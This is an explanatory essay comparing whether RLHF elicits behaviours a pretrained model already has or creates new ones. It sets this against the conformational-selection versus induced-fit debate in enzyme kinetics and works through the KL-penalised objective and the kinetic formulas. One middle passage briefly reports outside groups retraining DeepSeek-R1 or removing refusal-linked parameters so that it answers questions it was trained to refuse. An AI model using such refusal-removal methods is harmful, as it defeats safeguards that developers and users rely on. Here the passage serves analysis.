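# Does RLHF select behaviours a pretrained model already has, or reshape the model? The comparison with conformational selection and induced fit

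## What does it mean to say that RLHF selects or reshapes behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Without further training, a model sometimes names Paris and sometimes continues with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then a question about Italy. After tuning, it names Paris almost every time.

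A model that responds with stray questions may still have the fact. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that training text may contain lists of questions. Another question is a reasonable way to continue such a list. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports a similar example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might produce theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were text on a random webpage. InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version, answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

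A model can sometimes produce the right answer before tuning. Lambert gave the untuned Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It immediately answered George W. Bush, but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the same family, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Tuning may have made common a kind of response that the model already gave occasionally, or it may have built something in the network that was not there before.

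### From pretraining to RLHF

Pretraining comes first. Developers take a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the network's weights so that it assigns high probability to each token given the ones before it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

$$p(s) = \prod_{t} p(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

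The result is the base model. For any prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation $y$, and each run draws one continuation from that distribution. The "sometimes" in the France example therefore refers to a probability. If answers make up 20% of the distribution, about one run in five will produce an answer. Researchers call a model described this way a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

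The last step of the network's calculation gives many token sequences a probability above zero, however absurd they are. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, conclude that "the model could already produce it" is too weak a claim to be useful by itself. The claim also needs to specify how often the model produces the behaviour, with what prompt, and in how many attempts.

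*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, set out the standard recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining and changes only the text.

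Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted the reward model to those rankings. The usual assumption is that the chance of people preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

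Two responses with equal scores should be preferred equally often, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another should be preferred in about 88% of comparisons. The scores are a noisy stand-in for human judgement, because the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes its own responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Training of this kind, on responses that the model itself has just produced, is on-policy. The objective is

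$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $r$ is the reward model's score, so the first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one gives more probability to responses that the old one rarely produced. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The smaller it is, the further the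 policy can move from its starting point to raise its score.

Suppose the starting model answers the France question 20% of the time, and that an answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Raising the rate to 99% adds 0.79 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 1.54. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.15, well below the gain. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty exceeds the gain, so training would favour a smaller shift. If the starting model answered only once in a million attempts, reaching 99% would require a divergence of about 13.6, nearly nine times as much. The objective thus penalises promoting rare behaviour more heavily, which is one reason to suspect that RLHF mostly works with what is already common.

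That inference requires caution because the reference model in the formula is usually not the base model. A tuned model can therefore be close to its reference and still far from the base model. Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty from the SFT model. They applied no such penalty during SFT, which they ran for 16 passes over the demonstrations even though the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one.

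Two variants matter for what follows. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected response and trains the policy directly. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how far training has moved the log-probability of a response $y$ from its value in the reference model. For each pair, DPO minimises the loss

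$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely compared with the rejected one, relative to the reference model, even if the preferred response itself becomes less likely. Lambert notes that both often become less likely, the rejected one by more, and that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to responses that don't appear in the training data. If so, even a method that trains on pairs of given responses can promote responses outside those pairs.

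Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, which compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or runs tests on code. It is the main method behind recent reasoning models, and much of the evidence about what training can add comes from it. RLVR does not use the human preferences that define RLHF, so results from one may not apply to the other.

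### The two accounts

Biochemists describe two ways a protein, such as an enzyme, can come to fit its ligand, the molecule it binds. In conformational selection, the protein moves between several shapes on its own, and the ligand binds to one that already fits. In induced fit, the ligand binds first, and the binding changes the protein's shape. Measuring how fast binding proceeds can help distinguish the two.

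The two accounts of fine-tuning parallel conformational selection and induced fit. On the selection account, the base model already shows a range of behaviours, and training mainly raises the frequency of those that score well. On the reshaping account, training creates behaviours, or internal computations, that the base model lacked. No published work appears to have drawn this comparison explicitly.

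One mechanism need not explain every case. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Binding Conformational Selections and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* also describes a hybrid, in which the ligand binds to an existing shape and the protein then relaxes further. Fine-tuning might likewise start from a behaviour that the base model occasionally shows and then alter it.

### Where researchers disagree

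The selection account dates back to InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Similarly, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) described the result of RLHF as still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed".

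The InstructGPT results provide some support for this. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so the base model could already close that part of the gap without further training. The rest of the gap could be due to either selection or reshaping.

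The argument from budget has held up less well. Lambert reports that DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model, and the share has kept growing across the field. He has long argued for the selection view, which he calls the "elicitation theory", but now expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes. One of his examples for the theory is OLMoE, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised only the later training. That rise does not settle much, since it could occur whether the new recipe drew out old abilities or taught new ones.

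In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues against the idea that RLHF is a removable safety filter over a neutral core. Lin points out that SFT and RLHF update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, which produces a different policy and leaves no untouched original underneath. Lin also denies that the core was ever neutral, because pretraining text has norms and omissions of its own. Real filters do exist, but they are separate programs that inspect prompts and responses, and a company can switch them off without retraining anything.

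Lin's main case is DeepSeek-R1, which refuses certain political questions or gives the party line. Part of this comes from filters in DeepSeek's app and part from the weights. Because the weights are public, outside groups have been able to alter them. One group trained the model on uncensored answers. Another removed the parameters most closely tied to the refusals, and reported that the model then answered the questions and kept most of its benchmark performance. Lin concludes that the censorship is a substantial but partly editable component of the policy. The second approach is more informative here because removing parameters is unlikely to add historical knowledge. The knowledge behind the new answers had presumably survived the training that suppressed them, which fits the selection account better than Lin's general argument might suggest.

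Li and Liu argue that when the objective has a strong KL penalty, reinforcement learning mainly redistributes probability among responses the base model already produces, so a rare but well-rewarded response can become frequent. They call this capability elicitation. They define capability creation as enlarging the "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. The training method alone does not determine which of the two occurs. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can add behaviour that the base model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a tight penalty may create no new capability.

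The weakness of this distinction is that it depends on the sampling budget. A response that turns up once in 10,000 attempts is accessible with a budget of 100,000 samples but not with 100, so the same training run could count as elicitation for one laboratory and creation for another. Li and Liu accept this, and they offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique method of measurement.

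Lin's claim is about the weights, while Li and Liu's is about the distribution of responses, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Training can change weights throughout a network but affect its outputs only by making some existing responses more frequent. Everyone agrees that the weights change, but there is disagreement about what the change does. Evidence about outputs and evidence about internals may support different answers.

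### What depends on the answer

If the selection account is right, developers who want to know what a model could do before they finish training it can learn a good deal by sampling the base model heavily. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues for measuring the wider distribution that later training starts from, not only the first attempt. Its tools include pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so repeated sampling can reveal a skill that seems absent on the first try.

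If training creates abilities, no amount of sampling from the base model will reveal them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives grounds for both this account and the selection account. The probability of a response in the base model strongly affects how easily reinforcement learning can teach it, but a correct and sufficiently dense reward can teach behaviour that starts with negligible probability. Lin's advice to test the system as deployed, with its prompts, tools and filters, is sound on either account. Even if training only selects, almost any practical test of the base model would miss a behaviour that appears once in a million attempts, and training could still make that behaviour common.

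The same question applies to behaviour that RLHF is meant to remove. On certain tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. These are changes in frequency, which is all we should expect on the selection account. The old behaviour keeps some probability, and an unusual prompt or a little further training may bring it back. A service that returns 100 million responses a day would still give a one-in-a-million response about 100 times daily. On the reshaping account, training could in principle remove whatever produced the behaviour, so that no prompt would recover it. But such training could also create a harmful behaviour that the base model never had, and tests of the base model would not reveal it.

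## How do biochemists tell conformational selection from induced fit?

In 1894 Emil Fischer compared an enzyme and the molecule it acts on to a lock and key. He treated both as rigid and used the match between their shapes to explain why an enzyme works on some molecules and not on others. In 1958 Daniel Koshland proposed induced fit, in which binding changes the enzyme's shape. Jacques Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed an alternative in 1965, in which the protein already takes different shapes (conformations) without the ligand.

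Orosz and Vértessy (2021), in *What's in a name?*, trace much the same idea to two Hungarian biochemists, Brunó Straub and Gertrud Szabolcsi, who called it "fluctuation fit". Their paper was published in 1964, in Russian, in a volume for a Soviet colleague's 70th birthday. Orosz and Vértessy think biochemists almost forgot it partly because of the language, but mainly because there was no way to test the idea. The term "conformational selection" appeared around 1980 and spread only after 2000. By then, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which detects how the magnetic signals of atoms vary with their surroundings, could reveal shapes that a protein takes only a few per cent of the time. Some of these rare shapes resembled the ligand-bound form without any ligand present. This showed that selection was possible, but not whether ligands bind that way.

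### Two routes through four states

Take a protein with two shapes. It has the resting shape, R, most of the time when it is alone, and the active shape, A, most of the time when the ligand, L, is attached. Each shape can be bound or unbound, which gives four states:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} R & \rightleftharpoons & RL \\ \updownarrow & & \updownarrow \\ A & \rightleftharpoons & AL \end{array}$$

The horizontal arrows show binding and unbinding, and the vertical arrows show changes of shape. A protein can get from R to AL by two routes, which differ only in the order of binding and shape change. In conformational selection, the protein changes shape first (R → A → AL), and in induced fit, it binds first (R → RL → AL).

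On the selection route, the change of shape is uphill in energy because the protein has to leave its most stable unbound shape, and it usually falls back before a ligand arrives. On the induced-fit route, the change is downhill because the resting shape is no longer the stable one once the ligand is attached. *Conformational selection in protein binding and function* (Weikl and Paul, 2014) points out that if a protein binds its ligand mainly by induced fit, then at equilibrium it must also release it mainly by the same path in reverse. The protein changes shape first (AL → RL) and then loses the ligand (RL → R), which is conformational selection. The label therefore depends on the direction of the reaction as well as on the protein.

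It also depends on treating the two steps as separate in time. That is reasonable for a small ligand, which binds and unbinds much faster than the protein changes shape. When a peptide folds as it binds, the steps can overlap, and neither label fits well.

Every arrow has a rate constant. Let $u$ stand for shape changes in the unbound protein and $b$ for shape changes in the bound protein, so that $u_{RA}$ is the rate of R → A and $b_{RA}$ the rate of RL → AL. The ligand binds to the resting shape at rate $k_R^+[L]$, where $[L]$ is the concentration of free ligand, and leaves it at rate $k_R^-$. For the active shape the corresponding rates are $k_A^+[L]$ and $k_A^-$. At equilibrium there is no net circulation around the cycle, so the product of the rates in one direction must equal the product in the other:

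$$k_R^+\, b_{RA}\, k_A^-\, u_{AR} = u_{RA}\, k_A^+\, b_{AR}\, k_R^-$$

Michel (2016), in *Conformational selection or induced fit?*, notes that some published models of glucokinase, an enzyme that helps the liver regulate blood sugar, break this rule. Conclusions drawn from these models about the two routes are therefore hard to trust.

### What equilibrium measurements leave open

Suppose an unbound protein switches to its active shape at a rate of 10 per second and back at 100 per second, while the bound protein switches to it at 100 per second and back at 1 per second. The active shape then makes up 10/110, or 9%, of the unbound protein and 100/101, or 99%, of the bound protein. Adding ligand moves the protein from mostly resting to mostly active, which biochemists call a population shift.

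These percentages depend only on the ratio of each forward rate to its reverse. If the unbound protein changed shape a thousand times faster in both directions, the selection route would speed up greatly, but the populations would stay the same. So no measurement of populations can identify the route.

A rare active shape in the unbound protein likewise doesn't prove selection, though selection requires it because its route passes through A. *The Allosteric Mechanism of G‐Protein‐Coupled Receptors is Induced Fit, Not Conformational Selection* (Asadollahi, Gooley and Weikl, 2025) discusses a large family of receptors that carry signals across the cell membrane. Such a receptor can have a low level of activity with no ligand present, which shows that it sometimes takes the active shape unaided. A protein that binds by induced fit can do this too, switching to A and back to R without encountering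 a ligand while in A.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Asadollahi and colleagues observe that people who study these receptors often use "conformational selection" to mean population shift, which also happens in induced fit.

### How the speed of binding can reveal the route

In a stopped-flow experiment, researchers quickly mix protein and ligand and follow the fluorescence as binding approaches equilibrium. The signal is a sum of exponentials, and $k_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the rate of the slowest one, which governs the final approach to equilibrium. Researchers repeat the measurement at different ligand concentrations to see how $k_{\mathrm{obs}}$ changes.

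Paul and Weikl (2016), in *How to Distinguish Conformational Selection and Induced Fit*, give a formula for each route on its own. When there is far more ligand than protein, the rate for selection is

$$k_{\mathrm{obs}} = u_{RA} + \tfrac12\Big(\alpha - \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 4u_{AR}(u_{RA} - k_A^-)}\Big), \qquad \alpha = k_A^+[L] + k_A^- + u_{AR} - u_{RA}$$

and for induced fit it is

$$k_{\mathrm{obs}} = b_{RA} + b_{AR} + \tfrac12\Big(\gamma - \sqrt{\gamma^2 + 4k_R^-\, b_{RA}}\Big), \qquad \gamma = k_R^+[L] + k_R^- - b_{RA} - b_{AR}$$

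Under induced fit, the protein changes shape from the state RL, and more ligand keeps more of the protein in that state. The rate can therefore only rise with ligand concentration, and it levels off at $b_{RA} + b_{AR}$.

Under selection, the rate levels off at $u_{RA}$, the rate at which the unbound protein becomes active. When ligand is plentiful, it binds the active shape as soon as that shape appears, so binding can go no faster than this step. As ligand is added, the rate falls toward $u_{RA}$ if the ligand leaves the active shape faster than the unbound protein becomes active ($k_A^- > u_{RA}$), and rises toward it if the ligand leaves more slowly.

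A falling rate therefore rules out induced fit. Di Cera (2020) gives an example in *Mechanisms of ligand binding*: when sodium binds to thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme, the rate drops from about 570 per second to 88 as sodium increases. A rising rate fits both routes, but biochemists long tended to read it as induced fit. That reading assumes that binding and unbinding are much faster than the change of shape. Vogt and Di Cera (2012) examined this assumption critically in *Conformational selection or induced-fit?*

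The reading fails badly in one of Paul and Weikl's numerical examples, a pure selection process with $u_{RA} = 10$, $u_{AR} = 100$ and $k_A^- = 1$ per second, and $k_A^+ = 100$ per micromolar (µM) per second. With ligand in excess, the formula gives a rate that rises with ligand concentration, from near 1 per second to 5.4 at 1 µM and 9.2 at 10 µM, and levels off at 10. If we change only $k_A^-$, from 1 to 50, the rate falls as ligand increases, from 50 to 28 at 1 µM and 13.5 at 10 µM.

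An induced-fit process with $k_R^+ = 100$, $k_R^- = 101$, $b_{RA} = 8.9$ and $b_{AR} = 1.1$, in the same units, gives the same curve as the original selection example, rising through 1, 5.4 and 9.2 to a plateau at 10. The two curves coincide at every concentration, so better instruments wouldn't help distinguish them.

Paul and Weikl's way around this is to stop using ligand in excess. Their general formulas hold for any mixture of the two. For induced fit, $k_{\mathrm{obs}}$ depends on the total ligand $[L]_0$ and total protein $[P]_0$ only through

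$$\delta = \sqrt{([L]_0 - [P]_0 + K_d)^2 + 4[P]_0 K_d}$$

where $K_d$, the dissociation constant, is the concentration of free ligand at which half the protein is bound. If the protein concentration exceeds $K_d$, the induced-fit curve has a minimum at $[L]_0 = [P]_0 - K_d$ and is symmetric around it. The selection curve has no such symmetry.

The two look-alike processes above both have a $K_d$ of 0.11 µM. With 1 µM of protein and 10 µM of ligand, both give a rate of 9.1 per second. With the same amount of protein and almost no ligand, selection gives 10.1 per second and induced fit gives 5.4. According to Di Cera, the rates differ here because a trace of ligand hardly disturbs the balance between resting and active protein, so under selection the ligand simply binds to a fixed concentration of active protein. That concentration is 0.091 µM, and simple binding to it has a rate of $100 \times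 0.091 + 1$, or 10.1 per second.

Paul and Weikl applied their formulas to published measurements on recoverin, a protein from the light-sensing cells of the eye. The selection formula gave an activation rate of 31.5 per second at 30 °C, close to the 33 per second from separate NMR experiments, which also found that 3.2% of the unbound protein was in the active shape. The induced-fit formula matched the data well only if the protein kept the same dominant shape before and after binding, which contradicted the NMR evidence. When Paul and Weikl ruled this out by limiting the minor shape to less than about 9% of the bound protein, the data were at least 4,000 times more probable under selection than under induced fit.

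Di Cera warns that the method has practical limits, because proteins may clump together or become unstable at high concentration, and the fluorescence signal weakens when ligand is scarce. Weikl and Paul offer another check. Binding by conformational selection can't be faster than the rate at which the unbound protein becomes active, so if the measured binding is faster, most of it must take another route.

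### How much binding takes each route?

The relaxation formulas treat the routes one at a time, but a real protein may use both. Hammes, Chang and Oas (2009), in *Conformational selection or induced fit*, proposed comparing the flux through each, meaning the amount of protein that completes the route per second:

$$F_{\mathrm{sel}} = \left(\frac{1}{u_{RA}[R]} + \frac{1}{k_A^+[A][L]}\right)^{-1}, \qquad F_{\mathrm{ind}} = \left(\frac{1}{k_R^+[R][L]} + \frac{1}{b_{RA}[RL]}\right)^{-1}$$

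Each fraction is in effect the waiting time for one step, so the slower step on a route has more influence on its flux.

The invented protein with 9% and 99% active shape can serve as an example. Let ligand bind to the resting shape at 10 per µM per second and leave it at 900 per second, and let it bind to the active shape at 100 per µM per second and leave it at 9. These values satisfy the rule for the cycle. At 1 µM of free ligand, there is one unbound active molecule for every 10 resting ones and one RL for every 90. Per resting molecule, the selection flux is $(1/10 + 1/10)^{-1} = 5$ per second, and the induced-fit flux is $(1/10 + 1/1.11)^{-1} = 1$. The same calculation at higher concentrations gives:

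| Free ligand (µM) | Selection flux | Induced-fit flux | Share through induced fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 99 | 9.9 | 99 | 91% |

The selection flux can't exceed 10, because a resting molecule becomes active only 10 times per second. Induced fit starts with a collision between ligand and protein, so its flux keeps growing as ligand is added. Michel derives the concentration at which the two are equal:

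$$[L]^* = \frac{u_{RA}}{k_R^+}\left(1 + \frac{k_R^-}{b_{RA}}\right) - \frac{u_{AR}}{k_A^+}$$

For the invented protein, this is $10 - 1 = 9$ µM. If the result is negative, induced fit carries more of the flux at every concentration.

All three rows of the table describe the same protein, with 9% of its molecules active when unbound and 99% when bound. Only the amount of ligand differs, and the main route changes with it. The question of which mechanism a protein uses may therefore have no answer unless the conditions are stated. Hammes and colleagues expected many proteins to use a mixture of the two.

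Stenström, Diehl and colleagues (2024), in *Ligand-induced protein transition state stabilization switches the binding pathway*, measured the flux through each pathway in galectin-3, a human protein that binds sugars. Induced fit carried 73% of the flux at the lowest lactose concentration in the experiment and 99% at the highest, although two of the protein's properties seemed to favour conformational selection. Without ligand, it spends about 4% of its time in an open shape very like its bound form, and lactose binds about 270 times more tightly to that shape than to the closed one. The protein can open on its own, but attached lactose raises the opening rate from 34 to 27,000 times per second.

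Stenström and colleagues estimate that conformational selection becomes the main route below 2 µM lactose. This figure is less secure than their main result because it is an extrapolation, and putting the published rate constants into the flux formulas gives almost equal flux through the two routes at very low concentrations, with induced fit slightly ahead. They also assume that lactose binds equally fast to both shapes of the protein, which they defend for galectin-3 but not for proteins in general.

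### The neurotensin and adrenaline receptors

Asadollahi and colleagues' main case is neurotensin receptor 1, which responds to the peptide neurotensin. They fitted both models to stopped-flow measurements at neurotensin concentrations from 0.5 to 15 µM. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises both error and the number of adjustable constants, so a lower score is better. Selection scored 15.0 and induced fit 15.1, effectively a tie.

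The selection model reached its AIC score with an activation rate of 1.2 per second and a reversal rate of 0.6 per second, which would put two-thirds of the unbound receptor in the active shape. But crystal structures and NMR both indicate that the resting shape dominates. When Asadollahi and colleagues held the active share below 10%, the model's AIC rose to 33.8 and its curves no longer matched the measurements.

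Induced fit also has some direct support. In the induced-fit model, the bound receptor changed to its active shape at a rate of 1.1 per second and changed back at 0.015 per second. Separate NMR experiments gave 1.23 and 0.08. Asadollahi and colleagues call this good agreement. The faster rates do agree well, but the NMR value for the slower rate is about five times the fitted value and lies outside its 95% confidence interval. The stopped-flow measurements also used a heat-stabilised variant of the receptor in detergent, which may not behave exactly like the natural receptor in a cell membrane. The evidence against conformational selection is stronger than the evidence for these exact induced-fit rates.

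Asadollahi and colleagues draw on a 2016 study of the beta-2 adrenergic receptor, which responds to adrenaline. In that study, DeVree and colleagues used a small antibody fragment to hold the receptor in its active shape. This made ligands bind much more slowly, when it should have made them bind faster if they bound to that shape. In the active shape, two bulky amino acids close over the binding site like a lid, and replacing one of them with a smaller amino acid reduced the slowdown. I find this more persuasive than a curve fit because it tests the binding step itself.

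Asadollahi and colleagues conclude that induced fit is probably common among receptors of this family that respond to small molecules or peptides. DeVree and colleagues saw similar slowing in two others, the muscarinic acetylcholine and mu-opioid receptors. For most of the family, though, the conclusion is based on structural similarity.

### Is induced fit a special case of selection?

Di Cera argues that selection is the more general model. With ligand in excess, any set of induced-fit rates has a selection counterpart that gives exactly the same relaxation curves, the fast one as well as the slow one:

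$$k_A^+ = k_R^+, \qquad u_{RA} = b_{RA} + b_{AR}, \qquad u_{AR} = \varepsilon, \qquad k_A^- = k_R^- - \varepsilon$$

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac12\Big(k_R^- - u_{RA} + \sqrt{(k_R^- - u_{RA})^2 + 4k_R^-\, b_{RA}}\Big)$$

The reverse conversion doesn't always work, because only selection can produce falling curves. Di Cera concludes that selection is always sufficient to explain binding data, so induced fit is never necessary.

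The choice of model still matters for working out how tightly a ligand binds. In the induced-fit model of glucose and glucokinase, glucose first binds weakly, with a dissociation constant of 14 millimolar (mM), and the enzyme then changes shape, which tightens the binding. In the selection model, glucose binds much more tightly, at 0.63 mM, but only to the 10% of enzyme molecules already in the right shape. Both models give an overall dissociation constant of 6.3 mM, which is what an equilibrium experiment would measure.

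The neurotensin fits illustrate Di Cera's point. His conversion turns the fitted induced-fit rates into selection rates of about 1.1, 0.6 and 0.005 per second, and the unconstrained selection fit gave 1.2, 0.6 and 0.005. The tie in AIC was therefore close to a mathematical certainty, even though the conversion is exact only with ligand in excess. The tie was broken by knowledge from outside the experiment about how much of the unbound receptor is active.

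Di Cera's conclusion that induced fit is "never" necessary applies only to relaxation measurements with ligand in excess. The equivalence fails when protein is in excess, and his own examples include experiments under those conditions. They showed that a small peptide binds to thrombin by selection, but that heparin, an anticoagulant, binds to the protein antithrombin by induced fit, so induced fit is sometimes necessary.

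Di Cera also describes a test that works when ligand is in excess. Under selection, the rate plateaus at $u_{RA}$, which is a property of the unbound protein and so should be the same for every ligand. Two similar peptides binding to a thrombin mutant at 25 °C had close plateaus, at about 180 and 150 per second. Although the rate rose for one peptide and fell for the other, which seemed to indicate different mechanisms, Di Cera infers that both bind by selection and differ mainly in how fast they leave the protein.

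The equivalence may also fail for a working enzyme, which is never at equilibrium because it constantly turns one substance into another. Glucokinase speeds up with glucose in a way that the standard enzyme equation does not describe. Michel shows that conformational selection alone can't produce this behaviour. The behaviour can arise when both routes operate together, in which case the net flow around the cycle runs in the induced-fit direction. Di Cera accepts that his equivalence may not hold away from equilibrium.

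Di Cera objects that a closed shape could exist before any ligand arrives, so a lid alone doesn't rule out selection. That is a fair objection to an argument from structure alone, but it is weaker against the beta-2 evidence, where holding the receptor in the closed shape slowed binding. Di Cera is right about what the curves can show, but Weikl and his co-authors are right that other evidence can settle a case the curves leave open.

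### Rules of inference

The protein work suggests two rules for applying the distinction to other systems, such as a language model before and after fine-tuning. Finding the final state before the change shows that selection is possible. Failing to find it is evidence against selection only if the search could have detected a state that was rare but still common enough to matter. In recoverin, a shape present about 3% of the time was enough to support the whole process.

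Comparing how common each conformation is before and after binding can show that the population has shifted, but not whether conformational selection or induced fit caused the shift. To find that out, biochemists have to study the binding process itself, either by measuring its speed or by blocking one path and leaving the other open.

Even when one model fits the data well, researchers should also fit a serious rival. They should then work out what each model implies about the starting state, which they can often measure separately. For the neurotensin receptor, those implications mattered more than how well either model fit.

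Finally, a protein may bind by both mechanisms, in which case the answer is a proportion. For galectin-3, binding was 73% induced fit under one set of conditions and 99% under another, and neither figure means much without the lactose concentration.

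## How much of the enzyme comparison holds for a language model?

The comparison with proteins applies to a language model if each part of the protein system has a counterpart. A conformation corresponds to a behaviour, such as answering the France question or continuing with more questions. A behaviour covers many responses, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The share of unbound protein in each conformation corresponds to the probability of each behaviour before RLHF, and the ligand corresponds to the reward. The reward makes behaviours that score well more probable, just as a ligand makes the conformations it binds more common.

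The match is exact for the ideal result of RLHF, but much looser for the process that leads there.

### The best possible policy

The RLHF objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose training could give each response to a prompt $x$ any probability at all. The policy that maximises the objective would then be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

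where the constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for $r(x,y)$ and put the result into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is better than every other policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result was already known from work that treats control as statistical inference.

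Each response's new probability is thus its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence and the tuned model as the posterior. This view also explains the penalty, without which the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several that tie, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

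Only gaps between rewards matter. Adding 5 points to every response to a prompt multiplies every factor and $Z$ by the same amount, which changes nothing. Preference comparisons depend only on gaps too, so nothing is lost. If all responses of behaviour A score $r_A$ and all those of behaviour B score $r_B$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

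In the France example, the starting model answers 20% of the time, and an answer earns 1 point more than any other response. The best policy answers 40% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 99.98% of the time if $\beta = 0.1$. If the starting model answered only once in a million attempts, the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would answer about 2% of the time.

### A ligand changes the odds in the same way

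Suppose a ligand binds only to a protein's active shape, A, and not to its resting shape, R. If its dissociation constant is $K$ and its free concentration is $[L]$, then at equilibrium there are $[L]/K$ bound active molecules for each unbound one. The total amount of protein in the active shape is therefore $[A](1 + [L]/K)$, so the ligand multiplies the odds of A against R by $1 + [L]/K$.

*Monod-Wyman-Changeux Analysis of Ligand-Gated Ion Channel Mutants* (Einav and Phillips, 2017) uses a more general version for ion channels, proteins that open and close a pore in a membrane. For a channel with $m$ identical binding sites, each shape has a factor $(1 + [L]/K)^m$ with its own $K$. If the ligand binds to both shapes, the odds change by the ratio of the two factors, which levels off as the ligand concentration rises. Bounded rewards limit the change in odds in a similar way. If a checker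 gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds can rise by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

With one site and one binding shape, a reward gap and a ligand concentration have the same effect when

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = 1 + \frac{[L]}{K}$$

The odds of a protein being in one shape rather than another depend on their energy difference divided by $k_BT$, the scale of thermal energy at temperature $T$. In the RLHF formula, $\beta$ takes the place of $k_BT$. A small $\beta$ acts like a low temperature, so even a slight difference in reward greatly shifts the odds between two responses.

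### From 0.1% to 90%

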